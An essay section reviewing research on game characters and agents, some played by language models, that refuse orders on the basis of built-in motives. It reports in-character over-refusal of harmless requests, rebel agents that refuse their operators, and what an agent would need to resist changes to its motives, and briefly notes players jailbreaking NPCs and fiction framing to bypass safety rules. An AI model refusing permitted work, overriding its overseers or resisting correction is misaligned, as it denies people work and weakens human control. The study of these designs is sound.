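A character description can also lose its effect as a conversation goes on. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation. One was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which refuses to open the pod bay doors. In half of the conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in the other half the user made ordinary requests, such as a plan for four days in Lyon or a recipe for shortbread. Another model rated how well each reply fitted the character's background and style,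 and whether the character stayed in role. All three ratings fell over time, and they fell further when the user made requests. The characters' answers to a personality test also drifted toward those of the same model without a character. The conversations were well within the length the models could handle, so the models could still read the description.

A companion that takes orders all evening faces the harder of these two situations. The study didn't include orders that conflicted with a character's motives, so it doesn't show that honesty declines along with style. But a designer would have to test how the squire responds to his hundredth order as well as his first, whereas a built-in directive gives the same result for the same state however long the game has lasted.

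Some motives are also harder to give a model than others. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to continue scenes as 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model scored how faithful they were:

| Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

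Scores drop most when characters become selfish, not when they become cruel. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to get into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their battle of wits into a shouting match in which she gave away the location of a key and he revealed family secrets. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be helpful and honest. If that is right, an honest squire should be easier to play than a thief who refuses to share his loot. But loyal characters also lost many points, more than manipulative ones at every moral level that had both, so conflict with safety training can't be the whole explanation.

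Safety training makes refusals harder to interpret. In *Persistent Personas?*, models playing characters refused harmless requests more often at the start of conversations than the same models did without a character. If a squire won't pick a lock, the reason may be his honesty or the model's training. A designer could check by giving the same order to a character described as a willing burglar.

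### Keeping to a story under pressure

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep to a story when a player lies, hurries or changes the subject. The model in their benchmark narrates the whole story instead of playing one character, but it similarly has to respond to the player without abandoning what the story's author wants.

One study turned plot summaries of 100 films into interactive stories. Each story has a list of initial facts, a series of plot steps, and about a dozen commitments of three kinds. An *invariant* must stay true for part of the story, such as the player remaining undercover until exposed. An *ordering* requires one event to come before another. An *achievement* is something the player must eventually accomplish, such as obtaining the evidence.

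Gemini 2.5 Flash played a difficult player, limited to what the player's character could know. It might accuse someone before there was any evidence, or try to skip ahead in the plot. The same model checked each of the narrator's replies against the facts and commitments. A story ended at the first confirmed conflict, when all achievements were complete, or after 100 turns.

The narrator's prompt included the current facts and the commitments. It also gave advancing the planned story a higher priority than doing what the player said. This is the kind of ranking a designer would write for a character whose motives outrank its orders, and it often failed:

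| Narrator | Average turns | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Disregarded the player's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of the 100 stories, and one reply could cause several kinds of conflict. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories were still free of conflicts after 20 turns. Very few stories by any model completed all their achievements.

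The most common failure was contradicting the facts of the story. In the story based on *Alien*, the captain is on the bridge, but the narrator puts him in a doorway, waiting, and says he isn't on the bridge. Narrators also changed the player's actions. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sends a message, and the narrator replies that the player deletes it unsent.

The failure most relevant to refusal occurs in *Predator*, when the player starts a ship's self-destruct sequence and activates the escape pod. The narrator replies that the sequence has halted to await confirmation and that the pod remains dormant, but gives no reason for either. The benchmark allows a narrator to block an action if it acknowledges what the player tried and explains the outcome. A companion that refuses an order without doing both will seem to be malfunctioning rather than acting on principle.

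GPT-5.2 disregarded the player in more stories than any other model, but its stories lasted longer, which gave it more chances to do so. It had about one such story per 100 turns played, compared with almost four for Kimi-K2.5. Still, keeping commitments does seem to conflict somewhat with listening to the player. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a more elaborate memory, the share of stories with a broken commitment fell from 26% to 4%, but the share in which it disregarded the player rose from 13% to 38%. They suspect that the memory summarized the player's actions too roughly.

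Pressure from the player explains only part of the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average with a cooperative player, compared with 22 with a difficult one, but 81 out of 100 still ended in a conflict. One of the researchers narrated the *Iron Man* story against the difficult player and finished it in 19 turns without a conflict. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns on the same story but completed only one of its 13 plot steps.

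A squire has much less to keep track of than a narrator, so he may do better than these scores suggest. The scores are also for older models. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes game developers working with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which the benchmark didn't include.

### Adding structure to the prompt

A designer might try to make a character firmer by describing it in more detail. Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) tested this in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* with *The Interview*, a detective game in which the player talks aloud to three characters played by GPT-4o. The characters are an interviewer, who gives the player the case, and two suspects, Sarah and Mark. Sarah is guilty and has manipulated Mark, her lover, into confessing.

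The detailed version includes a structured file on each character, while the looser version has only a general description of each role. Mark's file has an entry for cooperativeness, which starts at "low". It rises to "medium" if the player uses phrases such as "you're not alone", and to "high" after phrases such as "we believe you".

Ten people played both versions for about half an hour each and answered 28 questions after each session. The detailed version averaged 4.28 out of 5 and the looser one 4.07. None of the differences between the versions was statistically reliable, but with so few players the study could have detected only a large one. Some players called the detailed version steady but "on-rails", and the looser one livelier but sometimes confusing. Delays and speech-recognition errors bothered them more than anything in the prompts.

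Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the detailed version. A program now looked up relevant parts of the story and selected the rules that applied to a character's current state before GPT-4o wrote the reply. They tested this version on 60 scripted prompts, without players, and GPT-4o also judged the replies. The interviewer became more consistent. The suspects' replies became less varied (from 3.20 to 2.75 on a four-point scale) and less relevant (from 3.50 to 2.85), although the researchers also describe the effect on Sarah as neutral. They conclude that structure suits a character who keeps the game in order but can harm one who has to improvise an alibi.

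Neither version checks a character's lines after the model writes them, so Mark may tell the player everything even if the file records his cooperativeness as low.

### How researchers evaluate these characters

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), by Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, analyzes 42 papers on game characters played by language models and related agents, selected from 377 that were screened. In 37 of the 42, the main safeguard against unwanted behavior was a description of the character's role in the prompt. Only two had a separate component that checked or restricted the model's output during play. In an earlier detective game, *Vaudeville*, players deliberately got the characters to break their rules and shared the methods that worked.

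There is no common test of believability. Some papers report how often an agent completes a task, some compare its text with a reference text, and others use one of several incompatible questionnaires. Sixteen papers don't compare their system with anything. User studies typically have 25 to 30 participants, often students at one university. Mian and colleagues want researchers to share a public game environment, a fixed set of scenarios and a standard procedure for testing players. Refusal isn't among the ten open problems they list, but the shared scenarios could easily include an order that conflicts with a character's motives.

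One literature review describes hybrid designs, which combine a language model with conventional game AI, as the clearest path to commercial use, but it found only two papers that test them. One of the papers covers *Killer on Board*, a game in which a behavior tree, a conventional game-AI technique, switches the characters between states and a small language model handles their dialogue. The game's designers found the model too weak to give the characters distinct personalities.

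### Letting a program decide and a model speak

In a hybrid of this kind, the game keeps its own record of the world and the character's motives, and the language model handles only the language. Suppose the player tells the knight to grab the merchant's amulet while he isn't looking:

1. The model translates the sentence into a command that the game recognizes, such as *take(knight, amulet)*.
2. The program looks up who owns the amulet and tests the resulting state against the knight's built-in directives. The directive against holding stolen goods returns true.
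3. The program rejects the command and sends the model the reason.
4. The model writes a refusal in the knight's voice.

The player can't get past the check by typing that the merchant has given her the amulet, because typing this doesn't change the ownership record. The knight can also give the actual reason for her refusal, whereas a model working only from a prompt may produce a plausible reason that didn't affect its reply.

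The translation can still go wrong. The model might turn the player's claim into the command *give(merchant, knight, amulet)*, so the program needs a rule that a player can't act for the merchant. Luo and colleagues describe a puzzle game, *IF:CARGO*, that handles this kind of risk by restricting the model to a small set of commands. Players write rules for robots in ordinary language, the model translates them into those commands, and the game checks each one before running it. The model might also have the knight promise to take the amulet after the program has rejected the order. Luo and colleagues warn that a game must distinguish what a character has promised from what the game has accepted.

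Other designs let the model decide more. In *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025), the model chooses the character's goal and a conventional planner finds the actions. The program could check the goal before planning starts and the plan before the character carries it out. Wu, Wu and colleagues' *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (2025) uses a director model to write a motivation for a character each time the character acts. Another model plays the character without seeing the script. The motivation is explicit, but the director rewrites it after reading what the player has said.

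*Thinking in Character* (2025) prompts a single model to write down the character's feelings, then its knowledge and opinions, then its goals and motivations, and finally what it plans to say. *CriticaLLM* (2026) uses a second model to judge what players may do in a tabletop role-playing game. Its designers tried eleven kinds of persuasion on the judge, including begging, lying about the rules and claiming authority, but the judge usually refused. In one attempt, a player tried to reach a chest two tiles away by stretching an arm like a cartoon character, and added that the game master was amused enough to allow it.

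| Design | Where the motive is | What compares an order with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The character description | No separate step |
| *Thinking in Character* | The character description | The same model, before it replies |
| Wu and colleagues' director and actors | A motivation written for each action | The model playing the character |
| A judge like the one in *CriticaLLM* | The judge's instructions, if designers add motives to the rules | A second model |
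| A program decides and a model speaks | Directives and game records | The program |

Only the last design's check always returns the same result for the same recorded state. A judge model is the best alternative when designers can't express a motive as a rule. Its task is narrower than a narrator's, and it doesn't have to entertain the player, but it still reads the player's words and can make mistakes.

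### What a prompt can handle that rules can't

A rule against taking things without consent wouldn't stop the knight from borrowing the amulet and keeping it. Given a one-sentence description of the knight's honesty, a language model has a good chance of recognizing that this would be dishonest, because its training text contains many stories about borrowed and stolen things. It can also handle a player who offers to pay next week or asks whether it is wrong to rob a robber.

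This flexibility also gives players more influence. Every five steps, Wu and colleagues' director estimates what the player wants and may adjust the plot to suit. They limit it to one change at a time because the model otherwise tended to add events that had little to do with the story. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) suggests that such characters may give players a greater sense of autonomy but also require more mental effort and earn less trust.

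A player sometimes has a good reason for an order. If the merchant stole the amulet from the player's mother, an honest knight should probably listen. A prompt-only knight can listen, but true and false stories both reach her as text the player typed. A rule-based knight won't be fooled by a false story, but she will also ignore a true one unless the designers have given the game a way to establish who owned the amulet before.

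The choice can therefore depend on what a mistake would do to the game. If the squire gives in during an argument about whether stealing is ever right, the result is an odd conversation, but if he takes the gold, the game has to deal with the theft. The NPCs in *Where Winds Meet* could keep improvising their conversations if the game checked the player's inventory before handing over a gift.

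## What makes a motive stable, and who can override it

Nothing that happens during a game can change the knight's built-in directives. But a real person who feels grateful may agree to something they would normally refuse, and years of experience can change what they care about. Researchers have built characters whose motives change in both ways, which affects how far a player can rely on a refusal.

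### Three ways to hold a motive

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not specify where R-HTN's directives come from. Once a game has begun, anyone who knows the directives and the state can predict a refusal, unless two directives clash. The program then checks its directives in order and responds to the first violation it finds, so the order in which designers happened to list them may decide what the knight does.

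Designers could avoid this by ranking motives. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) builds on a theory in which an agent's wishes have numbered priorities. The agent starts with its most important wish and adds each lower-priority wish only if it can satisfy that wish along with those already kept. Suppose the knight cares most that a sick child survives, then that she holds no stolen goods, and only then about the player's orders. She would buy medicine for the child if she could and steal it if the child would otherwise die, but she would never steal an amulet just because the player told her to.

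*VEsNA-Pro* (Gatti, Casale and colleagues, 2026) gives each character fixed traits and changing moods. Each trait or mood is a number from −1 to 1, and designers tag each of a character's possible plans with the traits and moods it suits. The program picks the plan whose tags best match the character's current numbers. Carrying out a plan can raise or lower the character's moods.

One of their formulas for the match is

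match = (*a*₁*p*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*p*ₙ + *n*) / 2*n*

where each *a* is one of the character's numbers, *p* is the plan's tag for the same trait or mood, and *n* is how many tags the plan has. Suppose a companion has the fixed trait "honest" at 0.5 and a mood called "grateful". When the player orders a theft, it can steal (honest −1, grateful 1) or refuse (honest 1, grateful −1). These numbers are invented, but the formula then gives:

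| Gratitude | Match for stealing | Match for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.425 |

If the player rescues the companion twice, and thanking the player adds 0.4 to its gratitude each time, it will steal on the next order even though its honesty hasn't changed. Designers who don't want this can leave gratitude off both plans, so that refusing beats stealing by 0.75 to 0.25 in every mood. They can also make dishonesty a precondition for stealing, so that an honest character never considers it and the trait works much like a built-in directive.

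Gatti and colleagues worry that a character that always picks the best match will seem too rigid, so they offer a random version in which a better match only makes a plan more likely. With gratitude left out, the companion would have a one in four chance of obeying each theft order, and about a 6% chance of refusing ten in a row.

The choice of formula can also change what a character does. In one of their examples, an office worker called Alice is behind on a deadline when someone invites her to a party. Her conscientiousness is −0.4. Going to the party has a tag of −1, and switching on her laptop has a tag of 0.05. Under the formula above, she goes to the party, by 0.70 to 0.49, because her conscientiousness and the party's tag are both negative. Under a formula that measures distance, she stays at her desk, by 0.775 to 0.70, because −0.4 is closer to 0.05 than to −1. Two designers using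 different formulas could therefore give a companion the same honesty value and get opposite answers to the same order.

Disliking a task may also not be enough for a character to avoid it. When a character has taken on several tasks, the program can give each one a bonus that grows while it waits, so no task waits forever. A companion that had agreed to steal something but kept choosing other tasks first would eventually commit the theft, unless it dropped the task.

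Gatti and colleagues tested whether people recognize the traits by having 93 participants each read one of four conversations between Alice and her colleague Bob. With two characters in each conversation, there were eight portrayals to rate on five traits. Participants got the direction of extraversion and neuroticism right in seven of the eight, but openness in only one. The researchers didn't test refusal in these conversations, and honesty wasn't among the traits.

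Motives can also change with experience. *la VIDA* (Addison, 2024) describes Alfred, a household robot stranded on an island without the family it served. Its old chores make no sense there, so it has to choose its own goals. Alfred has an identity profile, which covers its roles, beliefs, personality and ten values such as achievement and conformity. It also keeps a record for each kind of goal it has pursued, including successes, failures, frustration and average well-being. The program uses the profile and these records to rank the goals Alfred could pursue next. If two of its drives conflict, the stronger one wins.

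Addison contrasts Alfred with Coman and Muñoz-Avila's rebel agents, which put agreement with their own motives above everything else. Alfred weighs that agreement against how useful a goal is. An honest companion designed like Alfred might refuse to steal a loaf but agree to steal a crown. It might also become less honest if a few thefts went well, so a player could corrupt it by starting with easy thefts.

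In Addison's experiment, the version with motives achieved more useful goals on average over 100 runs. But it chose from six goals on the island, while the version without motives had three assigned chores in the family home. The longer list of goals could explain the difference, and Addison calls the results "far from conclusive". The experiment also didn't give Alfred any order that its motives might have led it to refuse.

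| How the character holds its motives | What can change them | How predictable a refusal is | What happens when they clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed directives (Muñoz-Avila and colleagues) | Only the designers | The same state gets the same answer | The program responds to one of them arbitrarily |
| Traits and moods (Gatti and colleagues) | Designers set the traits, and the character's own actions change its moods | Predictable if the player can tell its mood and the choice isn't random | The plan with the best overall match wins |
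| Motives that adjust (Addison) | Success and failure in pursuing goals | Depends on everything the character has done | The stronger drive wins |

### Believable motives and dependable ones

A companion that won't enter a town because its former sweetheart lives there may be more memorable than one that never steals. Audiences like characters with grudges, bad days and selfish reasons, and a villain needs bad motives to be convincing. But someone whose safety depends on a refusal needs it to be reliable. A blind person has to know that their guide dog will stop for every car, whatever its mood, and won't stop because of a grudge. Mirsky cites research showing that people's trust in robots depends strongly on whether the robots seem to perform consistently, especially when time is short.

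Consistency doesn't make a motive good, however. R-HTN used the same mechanism, including the same procedure for finding detours, to keep drones out of hazardous zones and to make a coward avoid monsters. If a designer replaced the monsters with beggars, the character would avoid beggars just as reliably. The algorithm only tests whether a state is forbidden, so people have to judge whether it should be.

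De Giacomo and Lespérance describe a character that is completely predictable and still has no good reason to refuse. They use a model from family therapy to describe how one person's suggestion changes what another wants. In their example, Fred would like to play cards or watch a movie, and Barney suggests a movie or tea in the garden. The only other option is to go out. Each option is something that both of them proposed, only Fred proposed, only Barney proposed, or neither did. Fred may end up wanting or not wanting each of these four kinds, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible styles. Four of them are:

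| Fred's style | What he wants after hearing Barney |
|---|---|
| Keeps his own wishes | Cards or a movie |
| Adopts Barney's wishes | A movie or tea |
| Contrary | Cards or going out |
| Wants only what nobody proposed | Going out |

Contrary Fred rejects even the movie he wanted because Barney suggested it. This makes him easy to manage, since Barney can get tea by suggesting everything else. A player who noticed this pattern in a companion could make it do anything by ordering the opposite, so its refusals would give it no independence.

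A character can be both believable and dependable. In the Ubisoft study, players who met characters that consistently reversed expectations later found them more believable than other players did. A moody companion can also be fairly predictable if it shows its moods before they affect its answers. Believability and dependability conflict more seriously when the character's motives are bad, because a story may need a character whose reasons for refusing are indefensible.

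### Who writes the motives

Authors or designers write most characters' motives, and players discover them. In the 2015 eBotworks proposal, users tell the bot what to feel and so help decide what it will later refuse. A user who types "sad" when the bot is in front of a box probably isn't thinking about future errands. If the bot later turns back at a similar box, her earlier instruction has overridden her later one. It would be odd if she couldn't undo this. If several people share the bot, though, someone else may have taught it the refusal, perhaps as a joke.

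Players also influence motives less directly. They can make a companion grateful by rescuing it, or give it successes and failures that change what it values. They may not realize they are doing this, and then wonder why the companion behaves differently. In the journal version, *La VIDA* (Addison, 2025), Addison randomly generated some of the numbers that linked goals to Alfred's values, and reused them. These numbers were adequate for testing the program, but they don't show that Alfred's choices would make sense to an audience.

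Mirsky warns that people could abuse an agent's ability to disobey. Users already get language models to bypass safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If an agent can decide that an instruction doesn't apply, a user may persuade it that a safeguard doesn't apply either. She therefore wants a second layer of protection around the disobedience mechanism. For a companion, this could mean that players can influence its moods but not its rule against murder.

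### How much should an agent refuse?

An agent with a good motive still has to decide how firmly to stick to it. Boggs and colleagues studied this in the 2018 experiment in which drones objected to spraying weedkiller near endangered plants. They expected to find an ideal rate of refusal for a given way of scoring the mission. Five drones and one operator worked on a 10-by-10 grid, with plants in 10%, 20% or 40% of the cells.

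Boggs and colleagues varied two probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The operator's resolve was the chance that the operator would reject an objection. The drone's persistence was the chance that it would then refuse anyway. Their "rebelliousness" scale is reversed, so a drone that scores 1 always gives in. They ran each combination three times.

As persistence rose from 0 to 1, the share of endangered plants that survived rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share of invasive plants destroyed fell by about as much. The operator's resolve made a difference of about 60 points. Boggs and colleagues suggest that persistence mattered less because it has an effect only if the operator rejects an objection. But resolve also has an effect only if the drone can give in. The drone sprays a disputed target with probability

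resolve × (1 − persistence)

so a full change in either one should matter equally on average. Something else in the simulation must have caused at least part of the gap.

They conclude that the right amount of refusal depends on the operator's resolve and on how the mission is scored, so a drone would have to estimate both. That may be good advice for a teammate, but it is strange for a character with principles, because an honest companion would seem less honest if it stole more readily whenever its player valued gold more. The drones also decided at random whether to persist, regardless of how many endangered plants were at risk, whereas a believable companion would resist an order to kill more firmly than an order to take an apple.

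In *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (2020), Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux wanted an agent to have a better reason for refusing than a probability. Their agent's goals are to remove every invasive plant and preserve every native one. It expects a goal, once achieved, to stay achieved. If its own spraying kills a native plant, that expectation fails, and from then on the agent checks whether pursuing another goal would cause a similar failure. If so, it drops the goal and tells the human that it refuses.

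In one example, an agent has five goals, which are to remove two invasive plants and protect three native ones. It sprays the first invasive plant and kills a native plant next to it. It then refuses to spray the second, which has two native plants next to it, so it achieves three of its goals. An agent that never refuses removes both invasive plants but kills all three native ones, so it achieves only two. Mohammad and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios, 100 for each number of goals from 1 to 20, and the agent that could refuse achieved a larger share of its goals.

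They also propose that the agent should learn why its expectation failed. An agent that believed weedkiller killed only its target could correct its model of spraying and then know which later orders to reject. The experiment didn't include this step. If it worked, the agent would start refusing orders it had previously accepted. A player who sees a companion do this can't conclude that its motives have changed, because it may only have learned what its actions do. In this design, the agent has to do some harm before it starts to check.

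### When a refusal is constructive

Aha and Coman make a broader case for refusal through seven episodes in the life of a woman called Cara. As a film student, she argues with her director. Later, as an engineer, she refuses to work on a dangerous product until her supervisor delays its release. In other episodes, she turns down a position that wouldn't teach her anything, rejects a task that would overload her team, and leads a protest campaign.

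They point out that readers will see Cara as the heroine of these stories, but may imagine a robot uprising if her name stands for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent". They argue that people and AI systems that work together should all care about safety, ethics and the team, so any of them should resist an action that threatens these. They call this kind of refusal a "positive no", and say it should come with an explanation and an attempt to negotiate where possible. The agent also has to deal with the consequences, including any loss of trust, though trust can grow if the refusal turns out to be right.

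The argument is strongest when the person giving the order shares the concern. Cara's supervisor, for example, presumably doesn't want to injure customers either. The argument is weaker when an AI system declines dull work because it wants to learn, since its user may not care about that. Aha and Coman ask what it would mean for an AI system to say no in order to develop an identity, as a toddler does. In a game, however, a companion that refuses to carry bags because it considers itself a swordsman could be entertaining.

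Muñoz-Avila and colleagues credit Mirsky with three requirements for agents that disobey their users. The agent should be transparent, meaning it explains why it is disobeying; justifiable, meaning its reason rests on principles people can defend; and controllable, meaning the user can override its disobedience. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave all three to future work on R-HTN.

A character can easily explain its behavior without justifying it. "There's a monster on the gold and I'm scared" is an honest explanation, but it may not satisfy a player who needs the gold to ransom a friend. A grateful companion could say that it stole only because the player had saved its life, which explains the theft but hardly justifies it.

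Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that an agent that can rebel needs to explain itself because it is harder to predict. People who know it can change its goals may also suspect rebellion whenever it does something unexpected. In one of their examples, a fire forces the delivery drone that avoids water to take a longer route, and on the way home it crosses the lake after all. When the operator asks why, the drone answers that it was low on fuel and that its desire to return home outweighed its preference for avoiding water. The operator learns how the drone ranks the two and can predict what it will do next time.

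Rejecting a goal altogether is harder to justify. The agent should show that it found no acceptable way to achieve the goal, but Dannenhauer and colleagues note that proving none exists is generally infeasible. They suggest letting the user propose alternatives for the agent to examine. A player whose knight refuses to get the amulet could ask about buying it, borrowing it or trading a horse for it. The knight would explain any problems with each idea, and one might be an acceptable plan she had missed.

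Too much explanation can also be a burden. Mirsky cites a study in which operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when they got explanations in a fixed sequence. A companion could refuse in one sentence and explain fully only if the player asks.

### Overriding an order and changing a motive

Even if the player can always override a refusal, the companion's motives can still affect what happens, because the player may reconsider after an objection. In the 2018 experiment, drones that always gave in could still save endangered plants whenever the operator accepted their objections. A motive that the player can override works like a strong request for confirmation. Players who learn that the companion gives in whenever they insist may soon insist automatically.

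An override makes most sense when the user may know something the agent doesn't, and less sense when the agent's job is to notice what the user can't. If a blind person could override a guide dog's refusal to move forward, they could step in front of a car that only the dog had seen. Designers may therefore want to let players override some refusals and not others. For example, a companion might steal bread under protest if the player insists, but never poison a well.

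Insisting isn't the only way to get past a refusal. Boggs and colleagues describe a robot, from earlier work by Briggs and Scheutz, that refuses to walk off a ledge until a human promises to catch it. The robot is still concerned about safety, but it no longer has a reason to refuse. The methods have different effects on later orders:

| What the player does | What the companion does now | What it does at the next order to steal |
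|---|---|---|
| Proves that the merchant stole the gold from the player's family | Helps to take it back | Refuses, unless there is another good reason |
| Insists, where the game allows it | Steals under protest | Objects again |
| Makes it grateful | Steals willingly | Steals again, unless its mood has changed |
| Lowers its honesty in the game's settings | Steals without objecting | Steals without objecting |

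Only the last method changes the lasting motive. A companion can resist every order to steal and still have no resistance to this kind of change. For example, a drone with a persistence of 1 never gives in to its operator, but its programmers can make it give in every time by changing one number.

Mirsky separates the user's control over an agent from its designers' control. She rates agents' autonomy from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 4, the agent runs by itself but the user can override it. At level 5, there are no human instructions left, so the agent could disobey only by rejecting its entire mission, as when a farming system replants the whole farm with a crop its mission never mentioned. However much freedom an agent has from its user, she wants its human designers to keep "ultimate control". A surgical robot might act on its own in an emergency, but its developers should still decide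 what counts as one.

None of these characters can resist a change to its motives. R-HTN agents don't reason about their directives, and the drones don't represent the fact that someone can edit their persistence. To resist, a character would need to know that someone could change its motives, predict what it would do afterwards, and have a way to prevent the change and a motive that gives it a reason to do so. A rule that only forbids the companion from holding stolen goods now doesn't provide that reason, because lowering its honesty doesn't put any gold in its hands. But a companion that wants the merchant to keep his gold, and plans far enough ahead, could foresee that it would rob him once it stopped caring about honesty.

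An author might want a character to resist having her motives changed. For example, a knight could flee from an enchanter who plans to make her obedient, and the audience would understand why. However hard she fights him, her designers can still change her motives whenever they want, as long as the enchantment is an event in the story and her actual settings are outside it.
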